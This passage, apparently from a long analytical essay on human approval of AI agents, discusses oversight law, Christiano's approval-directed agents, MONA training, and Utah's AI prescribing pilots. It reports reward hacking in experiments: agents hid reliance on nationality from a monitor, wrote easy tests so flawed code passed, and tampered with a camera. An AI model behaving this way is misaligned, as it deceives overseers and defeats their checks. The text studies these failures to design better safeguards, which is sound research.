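| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Understandable displays and training, but no independent facts | Not mentioned | Procedures for switching functions off | "Appropriate levels", which the directive does not fix |

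The rules mention authority and competence most often, probably because these are easiest to put in writing. A company can give a manager the title, the training certificate and the reject button before the system handles its first case. None of the rules clearly requires a source of facts that the system does not control, though California's text and the Amsterdam court's reasoning come closest.

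The rules also contain little about what happens after a person refuses, and none of the provisions in the table directly addresses whether the system can then send the same case to a colleague.

It is more understandable that the laws don't require proof of judgment. Lawmakers cannot easily put a required catch rate into a general law, because the right rate for a light bulb is wrong for a sprinkler valve. But regulators could require companies to measure their catch rates. Article 14 already says that people must be able to oversee systems "effectively". Regulators could check this with either the checklists or the experiments that Langer and colleagues compared, and their choice of method may matter more than the wording of the clauses.

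### Do oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks better wording will not solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that all three approaches rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes reliably, which the evidence shows they mostly cannot do.

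Green argues that this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. A government can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and reassure the public that an official has the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a democratic say before the agency could use the algorithm.

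In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list roles for people besides catching errors, such as protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing a process down or giving reasons for a decision. A benefits claimant may want to explain their situation to a human being even if that person is no more accurate than the software. However, an official who listens kindly but cannot change the decision does not protect the claimant from an error. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say which role a person is meant to play and to provide what that person needs to perform it.

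Johann Laux responds differently in a 2023 article on the AI Act. He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but thinks institutions can be designed around distrust of them, much as democracies limit officials' terms and require them to give reasons. Oversight would then be one office among several, with someone else checking the overseers. Laux's approach keeps human oversight while accepting most of Green's argument.

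The AI Act partly addresses Green's criticism. Under Article 14, human oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and testing. A provider must still meet those requirements even if a human oversees the system. Green's criticism applies more strongly to rules that exempt a system because a human is involved, as California's do. There, a reviewer who catches no errors but appears to meet the definition can leave people with fewer rights than if the company had admitted that software made the decision.

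Green's demand for evidence is also practical, at least for important systems. The Swedish mammography trial tested software and radiologists together, so nobody had to assume that the combination would work. Democratic review is less certain to help, because a committee that gets a vendor's 300-page file the night before a vote is in much the same position as the manager with the ticket.

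## Designing training and approval steps so that approval means something

Training affects approval because it shapes the kinds of plan an agent tends to propose. A manager has a better chance of judging plans that people can follow. The approval step then has to give the manager the facts, the time and the power to act on that judgment.

### Agents that act on an overseer's approval

Developers often give an agent a goal and let it find a way to reach it. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an alternative, the approval-directed agent. Before acting, it estimates how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. For example, a goal-directed maintenance agent might look for the action that cuts the water bill most. If the agent were approval-directed and its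 overseer were the fire-safety engineer, it would look for the action the engineer would rate highest after a few hours with the drawings.

The engineer's understanding then limits what the agent does. If the engineer would not see why closing a valve helps, the agent leaves it open, even if closing it would work very well. In return, the agent's mistakes should be milder, though it can still close the wrong valve. Christiano expected that an overseer who rated actions superficially would end up with a half-hearted agent rather than one that worked hard towards the wrong goal.

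The rating scale also affects whether the agent asks before acting. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a valve feeds the sprinklers, and the engineer knows whether it does. If the engineer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, closing the valve has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent closes it. If the engineer would rate "ask first" 0.995 whether or not the valve feeds the sprinklers, the agent asks. An engineer who can only choose "approve" or "reject" cannot express that preference.

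### What MONA rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method with a similar aim, called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It changes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of all rewards from the current step onwards:

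r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ is the reward for the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action that earns little now can still be worthwhile if it makes larger rewards possible later. Counting later rewards teaches a system to plan, but can also teach it to use one step to make a later step look better than it is. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

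MONA replaces all the later terms with an overseer's judgment:

r₁ + a₁

The new term, a₁, is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing the outcome. Because the training is short-sighted, any foresight has to come from the overseer.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The maintenance agent first writes an entry in the building's pipe register and later proposes a saving. A full entry earns 1 point and leads to a saving worth 2. A thin entry earns 0.8 and leads to an apparent saving worth 5, because the next reviewer has less information on which to base an objection. With γ at 0.9, the full entry is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and the thin one 0.8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3, so ordinary training favours the thin entry. Under MONA, the overseer's rating of the entry's future usefulness replaces the reward from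 the later saving. The overseer gives the full entry 1 point and the thin entry none, so the totals are 2 and 0.8. The overseer only has to see no good reason to prefer the thin entry, and doesn't have to discover what it would lead to.

### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three artificial settings. In one, agents based on a small Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, handled invented loan applications. An agent first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A second model monitored the rewritten text and penalised any mention of nationality.

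The researchers deliberately biased the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that really ignored nationality could therefore do only moderately well.

Agents with ordinary training scored higher than they could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Their summaries described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these agents' performance fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing it did not affect their performance.

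Both groups had the same monitor and rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training gave the first step credit for the success of the second, and MONA did not. The result is uncomfortable for approvers because the monitor checked every summary and found hardly any violations, while the agents were doing what it was there to prevent.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. They think the model rarely mentioned nationality even before training. When a check almost never flags anything, the behavior it is meant to prevent may be one that would not have happened anyway.

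In another of the three settings, agents wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Agents given ordinary training wrote tests that were correct but too easy, then wrote programs that passed them without solving the whole problem. The MONA agents earned less reward in training, but their programs did better on separate, more thorough tests, so a company that looked only at training reward would have picked the worse agent.

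### Why the approval has to come before the outcome

Waiting for the results before approving anything is sensible for many purposes, but it undid the benefit of MONA. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval of each loan summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made with it, the agents went back to using nationality, because approval had become another way of rewarding whatever worked.

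The paper ranks ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safest end, overseers approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not carry out. The researchers expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful a step will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does next. At the other end, overseers play out the whole task and reward the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A manager who waits for the month's water bill before rating the agent is close to this end.

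MONA can keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that expert players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct. They wanted it ready for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

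There is little later evidence. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returns to the third of the original settings, a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. In the released data from the original experiments, the agent given ordinary training interfered with the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. The agent trained with MONA never did so, and it completed the task as intended in 99.9% of cases.

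Those MONA results depended on perfect approval, calculated from a policy already known to be good. Heath replaced it with a model trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour, which is closer to what a company could build. With the best version, the agent still did not cheat, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases and mostly failed at the task. Heath trained it for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so more training might well have helped. The result leaves open whether imperfect approval can produce an agent that is both safe and useful.

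### What MONA leaves to the approver

MONA mainly helps with knowledge, one of the four conditions for control. It favours plans whose purpose the overseer can understand, and it removes the reward for using an early step to distort what people see later. But it doesn't provide an independent source of facts, so an overseer with the faulty pipe drawing would still approve the same steps.

MONA assumes that overseers exercise judgment. If they give high marks to anything labelled "routine", training will produce more tickets labelled "routine". Farquhar and colleagues say that the method does not prevent reward hacking within a single step, and that an agent still has an incentive to influence the person rating the current step. The valve ticket is an example of single-step reward hacking, because leaving out the sprinklers takes only one step. MONA therefore offers little protection against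 the problem Wen and colleagues found, in which models became better at getting wrong answers accepted.

Developers can reduce this risk by making each step small enough for a person to evaluate. That helps with a ticket, which is short, but a small step may also leave out information the person needs. For example, each of the two plumbers' orders was easy to evaluate and safe on its own.

The training method does not give people the freedom to refuse an act or the power to stop it. A low score during training makes an action less likely in future, but it cannot stop the agent from closing a particular valve. The finished agent also works with managers who had no part in its training, and they need an approval step that works.

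### Building a better approval step

The table matches five design measures to the four conditions.

| Measure | Condition it serves | In the valve example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the whole plan and its effects | Knowledge | The ticket lists other open orders on the same system | More to read |
| Add facts the planner did not write | Knowledge | The ticket includes a line from the engineer's drawings | Somebody has to keep the drawings correct |
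| Send fewer requests, chosen by stakes | Judgment | Only orders that could affect safety reach the manager | Nobody reviews the other orders beforehand |
| Make refusals final and free of penalty | Freedom to refuse, power to stop | The valve stays open until the engineer clears it | Mistaken refusals last longer |
| Plant errors | Measures judgment | Testers add unsafe orders and block them | Staff time |

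The ticket can show the manager the effect of the whole plan in one line, such as "From 9:10, the sprinklers will have no water", rather than in forty work orders, which would be overwhelming. Software other than the agent would produce that line by combining all the open orders with the engineer's drawings, and this would have caught the problem with the two plumbers. The ticket should also distinguish between "this pipe supplies nothing else" and "the drawings do not cover this pipe". A blank space can mean either, and a busy manager will probably assume the first.

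Limiting approval requests gives the manager time to use this information. Of 400 orders a day, perhaps 15 involve pipes or circuits on a list that the engineer keeps. Reviewing these for 20 minutes each takes five hours. The manager could spend another 40 minutes checking 8 of the remaining 385 orders at random to see whether the list is missing anything.

The engineer has to supply the list because the agent's own label failed in the original story. Random checks are a weak substitute for a good list. If 1 in 1,000 of the unlisted orders were dangerous, checking 8 a day would find one about every 125 working days, or roughly twice a year. Random checks would reveal a common mistake in the list fairly quickly but could easily miss a rare one until after an accident.

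A refusal should apply to the effect of an order, so that it also covers any later order that would cut off the same sprinklers, whatever its ticket number. Refusing should take no longer than approving, and the manager's pay should not depend on how many orders go through. Some managers will then refuse too much, so there should be an appeal to somebody who knows more, such as the engineer, who sees the original refusal and the reason for it. "Final" should mean that neither the agent nor a hurried colleague can reverse the decision, but a better-informed person can.

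### Using planted errors well

The first four measures can all exist on paper without changing what managers do. Planting orders that contain deliberate errors tests whether the measures work. One planted order a day would give the company 100 in about five months, enough for a reasonable estimate of how often a manager catches the errors.

The testers should also plant some harmless orders that look alarming, such as one for a red pipe that no longer supplies any sprinklers. With both kinds of planted order, the company can calculate D, which a manager cannot raise by refusing everything unusual.

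Somebody other than the agent should write the planted orders, since an agent that overlooks sprinklers will not plant one that affects them. Past accidents and near misses are a better source than the agent.

Planting errors also changes the behavior it measures. If the manager sees 15 real orders and one planted bad order a day, about 1 order in 16 is bad, far more than in ordinary work. Managers who know this will probably look harder. This is useful because they cannot tell which orders are real and so check those harder too, but the score is valid only while the tests continue.

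How the company uses the scores also matters. If catch rates fall in the afternoon, it can send fewer requests then. If it cuts the pay of managers who miss planted orders, they may protect themselves by refusing anything doubtful, which replaces one kind of pressure with another.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a version of staged approval on real patients. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne, as KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports. Patients answer health questions and photograph their faces, and the system recommends a treatment. The company says it had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases.

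Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

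Only the first stage has an approval step in the sense used here. In the second, a patient may have used the wrong cream for a week before a physician sees the case. That delay is reasonable for acne, because the physician can tell the patient to stop and most of the harm will be reversible. The same delay would be a poor choice for a drug that can do lasting damage with one dose.

To move to the next stage, which involves less review, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These requirements are sensible, but careless reviewers make the agreement target easier to meet. If 8 of the first 100 prescriptions are wrong and the physicians catch all of them, agreement is 92% and the pilot stays in its first stage. If they catch only 4, agreement is 96% and the pilot can move on.

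Using two physicians helps. If each independently misses half of the errors, both will miss about two of the eight. If one objection counts as disagreement, the rate is 94%, just short of the target. But two physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may well miss the same errors. It would be safer for each to write down a treatment before seeing what the AI recommends.

None of the targets the company has named measures how well the physicians catch flawed prescriptions. The state could measure this by having someone add 20 flawed prescriptions to the first 100 and block them before they reach a pharmacy. If the physicians caught 18, their true catch rate would plausibly be between 68% and 99%. That range is wide, but it is more informative than the agreement rate, which rises when physicians stop paying attention.

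The target of no serious adverse events is also easier to meet than it sounds. Even if each patient had a 3% chance of one, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients. Serious reactions to acne creams are presumably much rarer than that, so a clean record would be reassuring about very dangerous mistakes but would provide almost no evidence about less common ones.

In the third stage, the sample becomes the main check on cases where nobody reports a problem. If 10 of the 1,000 prescriptions the system wrote in a month were wrong, the sample would have about a 35% chance of containing none of them. Reviewing every side effect and escalation also helps, because those cases are more likely to have gone wrong, but it cannot catch the case of a patient whose skin condition the AI has mistaken for acne and who has not complained.

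The state is also an approver, because each new stage needs its consent. It gets most of its information from Nolla. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of AI Policy, says the company's monthly reports cover such things as how many patients it has served and "any outcomes they've observed". That would be a weak basis for an independent decision. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), offers a better one by allowing the company to give anonymised data on individual patients to outside auditors vetted by the office. Whether the state uses these auditors will probably matter more than the monthly reports.

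The reviewing physicians may have less freedom than the state. If they work for Nolla, every objection lowers the agreement rate and delays their employer. Having the state or an independent clinic pay them would reduce that pressure.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets an AI system renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Reviewing more cases makes sense with so many drugs. But a needless refusal can also do more harm in this pilot, because a patient waiting for a blood pressure drug may go without it, while someone with acne can usually wait a few days for a cream.

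### Limits set in advance

Much of the acne pilot's safety probably comes from a rule that the AI can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin. Anything else goes to a clinician. This limit doesn't depend on anyone's approval, so it works whether or not a physician is paying attention.

Nathan Wood (2026) argues for this kind of control over autonomous systems in general, using weapons as the main example. "Off-the-loop" weapons select and attack targets after launch, when nobody can intervene. Wood argues that people can still control them through limits set beforehand. Some limits are physical, such as a five-mile range that keeps a weapon from reaching a city fifty miles away. Others restrict when and where the weapon is used, or specify the features something must have before the weapon treats it as a target.

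Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working but enemy tanks may still be operating. Wood uses Sean Welsh's terms to distinguish the "policy loop", in which people decide on the rules, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, the policy loop is the one that has to be under human control.

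This view has considerable merit. Armies have long used anti-tank mines and artillery that nobody can call back, and Wood points out that a rule requiring direct control of each attack would also forbid many defences against missiles.

The argument is weaker when Wood uses "control" for cases in which the person doesn't know what will happen. Wood says that somebody who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it with gross negligence. That is a good reason to blame the shooter, but the shooter has no control over whom the bullet hits, which matters more to anyone standing nearby. The same applies when a farmer decides to plough at night. The people who set the weapon's limits controlled where and when it operated, but they didn't know the farmer was there and could no longer do anything about it.

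Wood also assumes that people use these systems in good faith and that the systems do not learn during use. An AI agent that works with ordinary language and hires people is less predictable than a weapon with a few sensors, so its limits should not depend on the agent interpreting them correctly. The lock on the sprinkler valves is a good example because it stops every plumber, whatever the work order says.

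How people write the limits also matters. The rule "Close any valve except those that feed sprinklers" protects only against the danger somebody has thought of. "Close only the valves on this list" prevents the agent from shutting off a pipe that nobody has examined, including one that turns out to supply a hospital ward's oxygen or a neighbour's boiler. The second rule costs more because the engineer has to inspect each valve before the agent can save any money with it. Since valves stay where they are, the company pays most of that cost only once.

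### Agents trained not to use people as tools

A lock protects one valve. Developers could also try to train agents to avoid treating people as unwitting instruments in the first place.

One starting point is the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, set out in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. The argument draws on the law that governs human agents such as brokers and employees. An employee keeps an independent duty to obey the law, which prevents an employer from profiting by having someone else break it. If an AI agent had no such duty, its user could benefit from illegal acts that no employee would agree to carry out.

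Obeying the law is harder to define for an AI agent than for an employee. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent and mens rea, which do not transfer easily to AI systems. Read literally, a law against intentionally damaging a building might never apply to software that has no intentions. The paper also notes that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI.

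The doctrine of innocent agency suggests a way around the first difficulty. Australia's section 11.3 requires that the conduct would have been an offence if the defendant had engaged in it personally. A developer could test an agent similarly, by asking whether a person who knew everything in the agent's records and gave the same instructions to the same workers would be committing a crime through them. This test covers the whole set of errands, so an agent could not pass it merely because each errand was legal. The developer also would not have to decide whether software can have a guilty mind.

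It would not have saved the sprinklers, because the maintenance agent's records did not connect the valve with them. A person with the same records would have been innocent too. A rule about explanation would help more with mistakes like this. It could require an agent to tell each worker what the job is for, what the job is likely to affect, and what the agent has been unable to check. A plumber who reads "I have not confirmed what else this pipe supplies" knows what to look for.

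Such a rule needs exceptions, since people sometimes have good reasons to withhold information from workers. A caterer may not need to know whose surprise party it is, and a drug trial can depend on nurses not knowing which patients receive the placebo. These cases are different because the workers would very probably still agree if they knew. A reasonable rule would therefore require the agent to disclose anything likely to change a worker's mind.

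Some developers already publish rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude partly addresses this issue with guidance that the model should see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power would need. That guidance concerns what the model should refuse to do for others, and a rule about workers would extend it to what the model gets others to do.

This kind of training can make honest explanations more common, but it cannot make the agent an independent source. If the training has failed, the explanation may be wrong just when the worker most needs it.

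### When an approval step is worth having

All these measures take time and money. For a single approval step, we can compare the harm it prevents with what it costs. The step is worth having if

b × c × H > R + (1 − b) × f × L

On the left, b is the share of plans that are bad, c is the share of bad plans that the approver catches, and H is the harm a bad plan does. On the right, R is the cost of one review, f is the share of good plans that the approver stops, and L is the loss from stopping a good plan.

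Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is bad, and the approver catches 40% of bad plans and stops 2% of good ones. If a review costs $5 and a needless stop costs $100, the approval step costs about $7 per plan. It pays for itself only if a bad plan does more than about $17,500 of harm. Leaving a building without sprinklers would easily do that much harm, but ordering the wrong light bulb would not. If the same approver were tired and caught only 5% of bad plans, the threshold would rise to about $140,000.

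Delay deserves more attention than it usually gets, because L can be a person's health. Utah's officials have a point about long waits and high prices. A slow approval step that protects a few patients from a bad prescription could leave many others untreated, and safety reports will not include those patients.

The formula leaves out false assurance, which can make a weak check harmful. The lock on the sprinkler valves might stop nine bad orders in ten. If the company removes it because a manager now approves every order, and the manager catches only four in ten, six get through instead of one. An approval step should therefore replace another safeguard only after tests have shown that it catches at least as much.

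Utah's agreement addresses some of this. Nolla may not suggest that the state endorses its technology or use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. These rules prevent the company from relying on the state's name or the patient's signature instead of making the system safe. They matter most in the third stage, when nine in ten patients without a reported problem will have a prescription that no physician has looked at. The company already asks patients for informed consent, and that would be a good time to tell them that a physician may not look at their prescription.
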